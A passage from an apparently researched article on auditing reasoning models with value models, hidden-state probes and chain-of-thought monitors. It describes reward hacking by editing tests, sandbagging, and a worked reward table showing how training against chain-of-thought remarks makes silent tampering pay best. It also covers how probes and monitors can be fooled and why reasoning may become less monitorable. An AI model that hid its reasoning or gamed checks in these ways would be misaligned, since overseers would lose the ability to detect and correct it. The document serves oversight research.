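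Real policies need not satisfy the identity. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, offer it as motivation for their experiments and say that it is not a proof. A language model first learns its probabilities by imitating text, so it may write "so" ten times as often as "hence" even though the choice doesn't affect the answer. Reinforcement learning stops well short of the best possible policy, and developers may not include the bonus. A policy could also have memorised which steps tend to work without estimating anything.

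### A step score from two policies

Implicit PRMs, which score a step by comparing its probability under two language models, rest on a similar identity. Here training penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference model, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. For the best possible policy,

β log[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the reference model assigns a step probability 0.02 and the trained policy assigns it 0.06, the step's score is β log 3, or about 0.11 when β is 0.1. If training had lowered the probability to 0.01, the score would be about −0.07. The score cancels out language habits that the two models share. An auditor who has both models can compute it without a separate scorer.

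But the identity again assumes that training has reached the optimum. When it has not, every difference between the models counts as value in the score, even a formatting change such as more bullet points. Xu and colleagues tried using the log-ratio to guide search on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The policy wrote four candidates for each paragraph, and the search kept the one whose probability had risen most between the base model and the trained model. Accuracy averaged 63.5% across three policies, compared with 66.1% when the search picked candidates at random. Comparing a policy with its own base model gave no useful guidance in this test, though a model trained specifically as an implicit PRM might do better.

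### Probes for correct answers

A more direct approach is to train a *probe*, a small model that predicts some quantity from another model's hidden states. The simplest kind is linear:

estimate = w · h + b

The hidden state at one layer and one token is h, a vector of a few thousand numbers. Researchers fit w and b to many hidden states with known outcomes, without changing the policy's weights.

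Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed the hidden states of six open reasoning models. Such models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again. The researchers split each chain of thought at these words and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract each intermediate answer and compare it with the true one. They then trained a probe to predict from the last hidden state of each piece whether its answer was correct. They allowed the probe a hidden layer, but a linear probe did well enough for many models and datasets.

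They measured success by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Most probes scored above 0.7, and the probe for a 32-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.9 on AIME problems. The paper says every probe passed 0.7, but its own results include a 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probes were also well calibrated. The average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers was mostly below 0.1, though it reached 0.14 on AIME.

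The scores were less reliable on unfamiliar material. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on MATH problems had an AUC of 0.76 on AIME, not far below the 0.80 of a probe trained on AIME itself. But its calibration gap rose from 0.03 on MATH to 0.28 on AIME. An auditor could still have used it to rank answers, but treating a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of a correct answer would have been badly misleading. A probe trained on grade-school problems had an AUC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

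This probe's prediction also differs from value, because a policy can write a wrong intermediate answer and correct it later, or abandon a right one. Zhang and colleagues came closer to value when they trained probes on hidden states from before the answer appeared. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way to the next intermediate answer and about 69% halfway there, compared with a peak of 79%. So the hidden states contained some information about whether the answer would be correct well before the policy wrote it.

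The policies did not make full use of this information. The researchers stopped the reasoning once the probe gave an answer a high enough probability of being correct, which cut token use by up to 24% without losing accuracy. The policies had been checking and redoing work that their hidden states already indicated was probably correct.

### Five thousand weights against a whole critic

Choi and colleagues compared a linear probe directly with a critic. They used POISE, their training method in which a probe replaces the critic, and tested its probe on four policies and five datasets. Each estimator had to predict how often the policy would answer a question correctly. The critic was a full copy of the policy with an output for a single number, while the probe for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter policy, had 5,123 inputs and one weight for each. These are the correlations between predicted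 and measured success for that policy, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation:

| Dataset | Critic | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math (mathematics) | 0.676 | 0.870 |
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 0.384 | 0.609 |
| AceCoder (programming) | 0.056 | 0.612 |
| ToolDial (using software tools) | 0.440 | 0.840 |
| IF-RLVR (following instructions) | 0.150 | 0.642 |

The probe had the higher correlation in 18 of the 20 combinations of policy and dataset, including all but one of those for programming and all five for GPT-OSS-120B, the largest policy.

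The comparison favours the probe, though, because the critic received only the question, while the probe also received hidden states from the end of the policy's answer and a measure of the policy's uncertainty about each token. In a separate test on DAPO-Math problems, a probe given only hidden states from the question had a correlation of 0.569, compared with the critic's 0.676. The settings of the two tests were not identical, since the full probe scored 0.834 in one and 0.870 in the other, but the probe's lead in mathematics still seems to have come largely from having access to an attempt at the problem.

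The critic may also have had too little training data. Both estimators were trained on 4,096 examples, which is plenty for a linear probe but perhaps not for a network with billions of weights. On AceCoder, the critic's predictions for Qwen3-4B were almost unrelated to the results, yet a critic built the same way for another policy reached 0.706 on the same dataset. The difference looks more like a result of unreliable training than of a limit on what critics can learn.

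The probe's main limitation for an auditor is that it estimates only the value of the question alone. It was trained to predict the success rate of *other* answers to the same question, so even when its input includes an answer, it does not estimate the value of that answer. An auditor could use it to identify problems the policy is likely to struggle with, but not to find the step where a solution went wrong. Choi and colleagues leave token-by-token estimates to future work.

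### Silencing the units behind the estimate

A probe can succeed even if the policy never uses the information the probe picks up. To find out whether the policy uses it, researchers have to change the hidden states and see how the policy's behavior changes.

Xu and colleagues trained a small two-layer probe to estimate value from the units (individual numbers) in a layer's hidden state, then removed its inputs, starting with those it weighted least. The probe predicted success about as well with 1% of the units as with all of them. They called the remaining units "value neurons", after brain cells that respond to expected reward. They then set these units to zero in a 7-billion-parameter policy, one layer at a time, and measured its accuracy on MATH500, which had been 75.2%. For comparison, they did the same to equal numbers of random units and of units ranked as important by Wanda, a method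 for shrinking networks.

| Layer | Value units silenced | Random units silenced | Wanda's units silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Silencing these units reduces accuracy to 1.2%, which shows that they matter but not that they matter because they carry value. A policy can do correct algebra without estimating its chances of success, so losing the estimate alone should not reduce accuracy that much. The units may have several functions, or silencing them may damage the network more generally.

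The researchers tried to rule out general damage by testing factual recall. Silencing the value units in layer 2 lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8% but changed accuracy on two sets of factual questions by less than 4 points. This suggests that the damage was specific to reasoning, but factual answers are also much shorter, which leaves fewer chances for general damage to cause an error. If each token had a 0.2% chance of ruining the answer, a 10-token answer would avoid this 98% of the time and a 500-token solution only 37% of the time. Comparing reasoning with factual writing of the same length would show whether the damage was specific to reasoning or accumulated with length.

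Xu and colleagues describe the interventions as preliminary and say that probes trained on different samples might select different units. They also worry that the value units may overlap with the few units whose activations are unusually large in any language model. Silencing several known groups of such units in layer 2 lowered MATH500 accuracy by at most 9.4 points, which is evidence against overlap explaining the results in that layer. They did not report the same check for layer 5, where the interventions lowered accuracy most.

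They also looked for units that track *changes* in value, which would be more useful for finding mistakes. They estimated the value after each paragraph by running the policy several times from that point, then trained a probe to predict the change from one paragraph to the next. In their examples, one unit in layer 5 peaked when the policy found a key step and dipped when it made an error. Using the probe to guide the four-candidate search raised average accuracy to 72.3%, against 66.1% for random picks, though the probe had trained on problems from the same benchmark. The correlation tests left out every paragraph that changed the value by 0.3 or less. An auditor wouldn't know in advance which paragraphs to leave out, so the tests don't show how often the probe would raise false alarms.

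### When the probe is right and the policy is wrong

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a policy's choices follow the values that a probe recovers, using three language models in two settings. In Grid, the model crosses a 25-square map and sees only the squares next to it, though its prompt lists everything it has seen so far. In WebShop, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits an instruction.

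For Grid, a linear probe predicted how far the model would be from the goal after each of the four possible moves, measured by the shortest path on the map seen so far. For WebShop, the researchers ran the policy 40 times after each of several possible clicks and trained a probe to predict which clicks led to higher average reward. They then compared the probe's top choice with the policy's.

| Setting and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the policy right | Both wrong |
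|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

An auditor who used the probe to predict Qwen2.5-7B's moves in Grid would have been wrong at least 60% of the time. There was a similar gap between a critic and its policy in CoinRun.

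The Grid target is a distance on a map rather than the policy's expected reward. Qwen2.5-7B got stuck repeating moves in 81% of its attempts, so its chance of reaching the goal may have been low whichever way it went. The Grid result therefore shows that the policy did not use helpful information about the route, but it is less clear that this information was an estimate of the policy's own success. The WebShop target is a value in the full sense because it comes from the policy's own continuations. In that setting, the probes picked the better product 80–84% of the time, compared with 49–55% for the policies.

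None of these experiments involved long reasoning. The researchers took every hidden state from the prompt, before the model had written anything. The two Qwen models have no special reasoning mode, and GPT-OSS-20B ran at low reasoning effort. Reasoning at length might bring a model's choices closer to the values in its hidden states.

### Why pushing on the probe's direction did little

Luo and colleagues tested whether raising the estimate for the better action would correct the choice of a policy that doesn't use a good estimate. They added a small vector to the hidden state, just large enough to change the probe's output by the intended amount. The policy's preferences hardly changed. Larger vectors in the same direction worked at some layers but not consistently.

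A probe can find a direction in the hidden state that predicts the value even if the rest of the network depends on a different one. For example, suppose two units in the hidden state always equal the value, so that h = (v, v), and the later layers use only the second unit to choose the action. A probe that copies the first unit predicts v perfectly, but adding 0.5 to that unit raises the probe's estimate by 0.5 without changing the action.

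The method that worked better, Natural Value Transport, starts from how hidden states change when the value really changes. In Grid, the researchers took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was blocked. They measured the change in the hidden state, Δh, and the change in the decoded values, Δv, and fitted a matrix B so that

Δh ≈ B Δv

In the toy example, B would be (1, 1), so a push along it would move both units and change the action. In the real models, such pushes shifted preferences towards the better action more consistently, especially in later layers, while pushes of equal size in random directions did not.

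The researchers then combined the two methods, using the probe to identify the better action and Natural Value Transport to push the policy towards it. On 100 new Grid maps, the success rate rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. Average WebShop rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, also rose by 0.03 to 0.09 for all three models.

These gains are evidence that something associated with value affects the policy's choices. But marking a square as blocked changes both the model's representation of the map and the values of its moves, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt change may alter more than value. The push could work partly by making the policy act as if a wall were in the way.

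### What the auditor needs to know already

Probes pass the access test only if the auditor can get the policy's hidden states, which anyone can do with an open model but which the developer has to provide for a closed one. The auditor must also label examples with their outcomes. Zhang and colleagues used known answers for this, while in WebShop labelling each candidate click took 40 runs. The number of examples can be modest, but labels are hard to get for open-ended work. The drop in performance between mathematics and logic puzzles suggests that auditors can't safely train a probe where answers are available and rely on it where they aren't.

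Labels make the output only as readable as a critic's, because a reader can't tell from a list of weights on unnamed units why the value estimate is high or low.

A probe may also be tracking something that merely correlates with success. Xu and colleagues compared how well their value units and question length predict, before the model answers, whether it will be right. The average AUC over four models and two benchmarks was 0.67 for the units and 0.62 for question length. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, length was the better predictor on both benchmarks. The researchers also reported the units' scores at whichever number of units worked best, which inflates those scores.

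A probe might also score well by detecting how finished a solution looks, since an answer that reads as nearly finished is more likely to be correct than one that wanders. Such a probe would miss confident mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this worry, because their probe predicted which attempts would succeed even when all were measured at the same fixed point, such as halfway to the next answer. But the probe could have been detecting easy problems. A probe can raise its AUC across many problems by giving high scores to every attempt at an easy one, even if it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem.

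The better tests compare alternatives within one problem. In Grid, Luo and colleagues checked squares where a known obstacle forces a detour, making the straight-line distance wrong, and their probes still recovered the right distances. The WebShop tests also compared products within a single situation, although counting the words a product shares with the instruction was a strong baseline there. For long reasoning, an auditor could sample several continuations of the same partial proof, match them for length, and check whether the probe ranks them correctly.

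### A probe is a small value model

A probe that predicts success from partial work is a separate learned network with a known target, so it meets the definition of a value model. An auditor who uses a probe to find values in a policy's hidden states therefore still needs an explicit value model, but can build a small one later, on top of the policy.

A probe closely resembles a critic. The critic that Choi and colleagues used for comparison started as a copy of the policy with a new output layer. Before training, such a critic is a linear probe on the policy's hidden states with unfitted weights. Critic training then adjusts the copied layers as well as the output layer, whereas probe training adjusts only the output layer. AlphaZero falls in between, because training adjusts its shared layers for both its policy and value outputs.

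So explicit values and values absorbed into a policy differ partly in when someone builds the tool for reading them, since a developer trains a critic during training and an auditor fits a probe afterwards. The auditor can choose a different target, such as whether the next answer is correct, and can fit the probe to the exact policy in use, which avoids relying on a critic saved from an earlier stage of training.

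A critic and a probe still differ in where the calculation happens. A critic can learn to compute things that the policy never computes, so an accurate critic is not evidence that the policy has the same information. A linear probe can do little more than add up what is already in the hidden state, so when it succeeds, the policy must have done most of the computation, though perhaps for some other purpose. This inference becomes weaker as the probe gains layers, because the probe may be working out the value itself. Xu and colleagues' value probe had a hidden layer of 1,024 units, so its success is weaker evidence about how directly the policy represents value than a linear probe's would be.

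### What happens if training uses the probe

Choi and colleagues used their probe as a baseline during training. The policy wrote two answers to each question, and the probe computed the baseline for each answer from the other's hidden states, which kept the baseline independent of the answer being judged. When the researchers used each answer's own hidden states instead, the trained policy averaged 40.7% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.1% with the swap.

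They refitted the probe at every step on recent answers. Its accuracy, checked every 40 steps, stayed roughly constant while the policy improved, so a probe can stay accurate as the policy changes if someone keeps supplying outcomes. For Qwen3-4B, the method averaged 58.1% on 17 benchmarks, slightly better than the 57.2% for PPO with a full critic.

This does not test robustness, because a baseline gives the policy no incentive to raise the probe's estimate. Rewarding the policy for a high estimate would create that incentive, but none of these four studies tried it. With that reward, the policy might learn to write text that leads to high-scoring hidden states, as policies trained against PRMs learned to write pleasantries. A probe is also vulnerable in a way that a separate PRM is not, because its input comes from the network being trained. An update can therefore change the hidden states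 that a given text produces. In the toy example, raising the first unit to 1 in every situation would give a perfect score without changing any action.

Luo and colleagues came close to demonstrating this by hand when their small pushes changed the probe's estimate but left the policy's preferences almost untouched. Refitting the probe on fresh outcomes would reveal this drift, because the first unit would no longer predict success and the new probe would have to use the second. An auditor who suspects that a developer has trained against a probe should therefore fit a new one before trusting the old one's scores.

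## Reading value judgements from the chain of thought

An auditor has to train a probe on labelled outcomes to get a value estimate from hidden states, and the probe outputs only a number. But reasoning models often write down how well an attempt is going, in sentences that anyone who knows the subject can read.

### What the text adds to a score

Suppose a policy has to decide whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, starting from zero. Its chain of thought might look like this invented example, with the evaluative sentences in italics:

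> For n = 0, 1 and 2 the values are 41, 43 and 47, which are all prime. I could try induction. *But knowing that one value is prime doesn't help with the next, so this won't work.* *A counterexample looks easier, and the best bet is an n that makes every term divisible by 41.* For n = 41 the value is 41² + 41 + 41 = 41 × 43, which isn't prime. *That settles it.*

The first italic sentence gives a verdict on induction and the reason for it, and the second gives the approach the policy intends to take instead. A value model might have estimated the chance of success at 0.5 during the attempt at induction and 0.9 after the switch. An auditor would see from the rise that the policy's prospects had improved, but not why.

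Written verdicts can also distinguish cases that have the same value. In the earlier example, the policy that fixed the bug and the policy that edited the tests both had a value of 0.9. If the second policy writes that it is going to edit the tests, a reader can tell them apart immediately.

However, these sentences are not value estimates in the strict sense. "This won't work" is about induction, while V(s) is about the whole attempt and may well rise when the policy abandons a dead end. "Looks easier" could mean a 60% or a 95% chance of success.

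An auditor could test the verdict on induction by making the policy persist with it many times and counting the successes. The monitoring studies described below did not run this test, so they don't show how accurate such verdicts are. There is some reason to doubt them, since the policy in the worked case from *Bringing Value Models Back* dismissed a valid solution. The policies that Zhang and colleagues probed also often wrote "wait" and tried again when their hidden states already indicated that the answer was probably right.

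### Which property an auditor needs

Researchers use four terms for what makes a chain of thought useful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines *legibility* as whether a person can read and follow the text, and *coverage* as whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the final output. *Faithfulness* is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the output. *Monitorability* is whether a monitor, usually another language model, can use the text to detect a behaviour of interest.

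The trace above is legible and has good coverage, but it may not be faithful. The polynomial is a famous one, so the policy may have memorised the counterexample in training and written the search for it as a plausible story. Whether that matters depends on what the auditor wants to do:

| The auditor's purpose | What the auditor needs | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Check the answer | Legibility and coverage | Follow the factorisation 41 × 43 |
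| Catch a particular misbehaviour | Monitorability for that behaviour | Notice if the policy plans to open a file of answers |
| Learn why the policy changed its approach | Faithfulness | Establish whether the objection to induction caused the switch |

Faithfulness is the hardest of these to establish. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) count a step as faithful only if the hidden states represent its content and that representation helps cause the output. As with a critic's written reasons, an auditor could change "this won't work" to "this should work" and see whether the policy stays with induction. If it did, the edit would show that the written verdict influences what follows, but the policy might still have reached its original verdict for some other reason.

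Monitorability is easier to measure but depends on the monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, so a better monitor can raise monitorability without any change in the agent. Li and colleagues also require the monitor to beat a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common verdict.

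### Scores for legibility and coverage

Emmons and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. They illustrated the grades with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4:

| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reasoning in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" | 4 | 2 |
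| A correct derivation of 5, then a switch to an invented theorem that gives 2.92, with 5 as the final answer | 4 | 4 |

The trace in the last row rejects the correct method as wrong and adopts a nonsensical one, but the final answer follows neither decision. The trace still gets full marks because it contains the reasoning needed for the answer in readable form. High scores therefore don't guarantee that a trace's value judgements are right or that the policy acts on them.

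To check the grader, the researchers damaged good chains of thought in known ways. Encoding the text or rewriting it in a fictional language cut legibility to 0–50% of the maximum, and deleting important steps lowered coverage. They then graded five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on difficult mathematics, science and puzzle questions. Legibility averaged 97–100% of the maximum and coverage 95–99%.

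On this evidence, the text is far more readable than a probe's weights or a critic's bare score. But the researchers graded only correct answers, because confused reasoning on failed problems would have mixed the models' ability into the scores. An auditor may be most interested in the failures. Coverage also depends on the grader, since a strong model may not notice a missing step that a person would need. The scores also describe only how models write by default, so they don't measure how readable the text would be if a model were trying to hide something.

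### Whether the policy has to write its verdicts down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, gives two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal what a model is doing. The model may need to write down its reasoning to complete the task, or it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to.

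A model needs a chain of thought for long calculations because a single forward pass can perform only a limited number of dependent steps, which may also limit ordinary critics. In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token that the model writes. If each layer could perform one step, a 40-layer network would need at least 25 passes for 1,000 dependent steps, and it would have to carry the intermediate results in its text.

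This argument applies better to long calculations than to value judgements. Deciding that an approach is failing may take only a single forward pass, and Zhang and colleagues' probes could often predict from the hidden states whether an answer would be right before the policy had written it. A policy could therefore abandon induction without writing that it won't work. Such judgements probably appear in the chain of thought mostly because models learned to reason from human writing, in which people comment on their progress. Korbak and colleagues describe monitoring that relies on such a tendency as "not generally robust", though it can still catch misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed.

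OpenAI's study measured how much reading the chain of thought helps in practice, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some evaluations add something to the task, such as a hint, and test whether a monitor can find evidence in the chain of thought that the addition changed the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. A third group tests whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether the model exploited a flaw in its reward.

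In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. This is good evidence that the chain of thought bears on behaviour, because the comparison isolates what the text contributes. Results varied by subject, though, and monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tested whether OpenAI's monitors could detect reasoning about pleasing the user.

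Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but this took more computation. Monitors also did better when the researchers asked the model follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Much of that gain came from the chain of thought the model wrote before replying, since monitors improved less when they saw only the reply.

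### A monitor that failed and one that succeeded

Li and colleagues studied two cases in which evidence about a model's hidden states and evidence about a monitor supported different conclusions. In the first, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. Probes on its hidden states detected, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.98, whether its reasoning had identified a flaw, traced the flow of data or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw.

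The researchers then removed the part of the hidden state that the flaw-identification probe used. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions instead. This is modest evidence that the representation affected the answer, because a difference this large could arise by chance about 5% of the time.

Three OpenAI models then acted as a jury on 59 analyses, labelling each one correct, partially correct or incorrect. They could see the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury agreed with the human label 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three tested models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It unanimously accepted a false claim that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The functions that measure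 and copy the string stop at the same null character, so the copy fits.

The probes predicted whether a step was present in the reasoning, while the jury had to judge whether the analysis was right. A classifier that read only the text also did about as well as the probes. The results therefore don't show that the hidden states contained the answer and the jury missed it. The jury's failure is still a warning that a monitor reading value judgements from text can accept a wrong verdict because the reasons sound plausible. Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors than the ones they tested.

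Their second case used 398 factual questions. Each came in several versions, including one with no hint and one claiming that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option. With the claim, the model chose that option 112 times. A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly classified all 22 cases it was given, including 11 in which the claim had swayed the model. But the monitor also had the correct answers, and simply comparing them with the model's answers would have given the same result, so this doesn't show that the monitor gained anything from the reasoning.

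The researchers also tried to find where in the network the expert's claim took effect. They copied hidden states from a run without the claim into a run with it, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct answer returned:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is how strongly the model favours the correct option over the hinted one. If m is 4 without the expert's claim, −2 with it and 1 after copying, then copying restored 3 of the 6 points lost, so R is 3/6. Seven tests of this kind did not find a compact part of the network that reliably controlled the effect. The mechanism may be spread across the network, or the tests may have been too weak to find it. About 73% of the selected traces mentioned the expert, but a mention doesn't establish that the model changed its answer for the reason it gave.

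### When training rewards what the text looks like

Models that exploit flaws in their reward have often written about doing so in their reasoning, with remarks such as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues draw this observation partly from a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, which also found that a monitor could catch more misbehaviour by reading the reasoning than by watching actions alone. According to *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI's account of several training errors, the company has shown that penalising such remarks during training can backfire. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks well behaved may leave out the incriminating thoughts and go on misbehaving.

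The incentives are easy to see in the bug-fixing example. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, while editing the tests makes the program pass 90% of the time. The policy's average reward then depends on what training does with the text:

| What the policy does | Reward for passing only | Minus 0.7 if a monitor sees talk of editing tests | Minus 0.01 for each sentence about editing tests |
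|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to fix the bug | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Edits the tests and writes one sentence about it | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Edits the tests and doesn't mention it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the penalty, open tampering gets less reward than an honest attempt, but silent tampering still gets the most. When reward depends only on passing, both kinds of tampering get the same reward, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to remove the sentence that reveals the tampering, and no pressure to keep it. Even a tiny penalty for length would then favour leaving the sentence out.

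Korbak and colleagues list other ways the chain of thought could change without anyone grading it. Reinforcement learning on outcomes may let it drift from ordinary language. Training that makes final answers look good may also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. So far the drift may have been small. In its study, OpenAI followed two of its large training runs and found no meaningful loss of monitorability, though two runs can't rule out a loss at larger scales.

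Using a process reward model (PRM) as a reward puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, because the PRM scores the steps in that chain. The developer gains a separate scorer to examine, but the text might become less reliable evidence of how the policy reasons. Dropping the PRM removed this pressure, although DeepSeek's researchers gave other reasons for dropping it. A critic used only as a baseline is less of a concern, because it doesn't change which answers training favours on average.

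The chain of thought and the PRM also fail in different ways. An exploited PRM gives bad work a high score, but an auditor may spot the exploit by reading the work, as with the pleasantries. When a policy learns to keep incriminating remarks out of its reasoning, the text may look normal, and an auditor needs other evidence of the misbehaviour to discover that anything is missing.

### Keeping the text away from graders

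OpenAI's policy is not to grade chains of thought directly while training reasoning models, which in practice means hiding them from the automated graders. These graders are often language models that read an answer and help set its reward. OpenAI has failed to follow this policy several times. In 2026 it discovered that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. It found no clear drop in monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

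*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw a draft, mostly agrees with this analysis. The reviewer estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the errors would otherwise have raised about deploying the models. The remaining worry is that, in a large enough run, occasional penalties might teach a model to stop making a rare remark without visibly changing its overall monitorability score. The affected grader handled 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those and been marked down each time, the penalty would have applied to 15 attempts in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.)

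Even then, a monitor might catch the model planning a harmful action, because the training would have removed only remarks about its goals. But an auditor would have lost early evidence of what the model was inclined to do. The reviewer sees perhaps a 3% chance that the errors taught the models to suppress anything of this kind.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. It accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error affected three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An auditor therefore can't take a developer's policy as proof that the chain of thought was free from direct pressure. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that developers should have to produce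 structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation could record what each grader had access to.

### What a reader can expect from current models

Some evidence from early 2026 suggested that models had little ability to disguise their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that researchers asked more than 13 models to follow instructions about the chain of thought itself, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. Most models succeeded less than 10% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. Training on verifiable rewards had reduced their ability to follow such instructions by more than a factor of ten.

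That reassurance is out of date. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and says that developers need auditing techniques beyond the chain of thought.

Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's researchers attribute the trend since GPT-5 partly to more capable models, which can solve harder problems without writing out each step, and partly to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation. The researchers also caution that a model with more control over its reasoning is not necessarily better at evading monitors.

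Changes in architecture could weaken the argument that models need to write out their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which send information through the same layers several times before producing a token. If the 40-layer network in the earlier example made four loops per token, it could perform 1,000 dependent steps in 7 tokens instead of 25. Several safety experts told Fortune they were mainly concerned about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until none of the reasoning appeared in text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 position paper. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he now expects auditing methods to degrade further and proposes limits on development until there is, for example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

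Access is a more immediate obstacle for outside auditors. Anyone can read the full reasoning of an open model such as R1, but developers of closed models may release only a summary. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may omit hedging, backtracking and self-correction, where a policy's value judgements tend to appear. A summary of the prime-number trace might mention the counterexample at n = 41 but omit the policy's reasons for giving up on induction.

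## What oversight loses when the value model goes

Outsiders can read a summary of a closed model's reasoning, but they have had almost no access to closed developers' value models. We therefore need to know what auditors could ever obtain before we can work out what they lost.

### What outsiders could obtain

Most public value models come from research groups and open developers. Tiwari and colleagues could attack the Skywork and Qwen PRMs because the developers had released the weights. Wang, Zhou and colleagues released the value model from their search experiments. In 2025, Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open research project, published PPO critics in four sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. OpenAI released the human step labels behind Lightman and colleagues' PRM, but not the PRM.

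No leading closed developer appears to have published the critic from a frontier reasoning model, or to have said whether it keeps critics after training. For these systems, auditors have lost a tool they might have obtained but had not been using.

Outsiders have occasionally had more access to reasoning. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and exposed many cases of cheating.

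In September 2026, two developers promised much broader access. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* reports that Anthropic is giving outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants every frontier developer to give such evaluators "employee-like access". The evaluators' duties include checking that the company follows its stated practices and helping to assess training pipelines as well as finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same.

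Access to training pipelines could matter more than the release of any single network. An embedded evaluator could ask how the reward works, whether a critic exists and which graders saw the chain of thought. But nobody can examine a critic that the developer has deleted, and the commitments to such access are voluntary. In arguing for them, Amodei admits that in Anthropic's long safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

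### A score for every step

Researchers have used critics' token-by-token scores to study game-playing agents and mathematical reasoning, but no published audit of a commercial reasoning model appears to have relied on them.

An auditor who can run the policy from any point in an answer can measure value without a critic. Suppose the auditor samples 100 continuations from each of 20 evenly spaced points in a 10,000-token answer. That takes 2,000 runs averaging about 5,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total, which costs about $100 at $10 per million tokens. This is affordable for one suspicious answer, but checking a million answers would cost $100 million.

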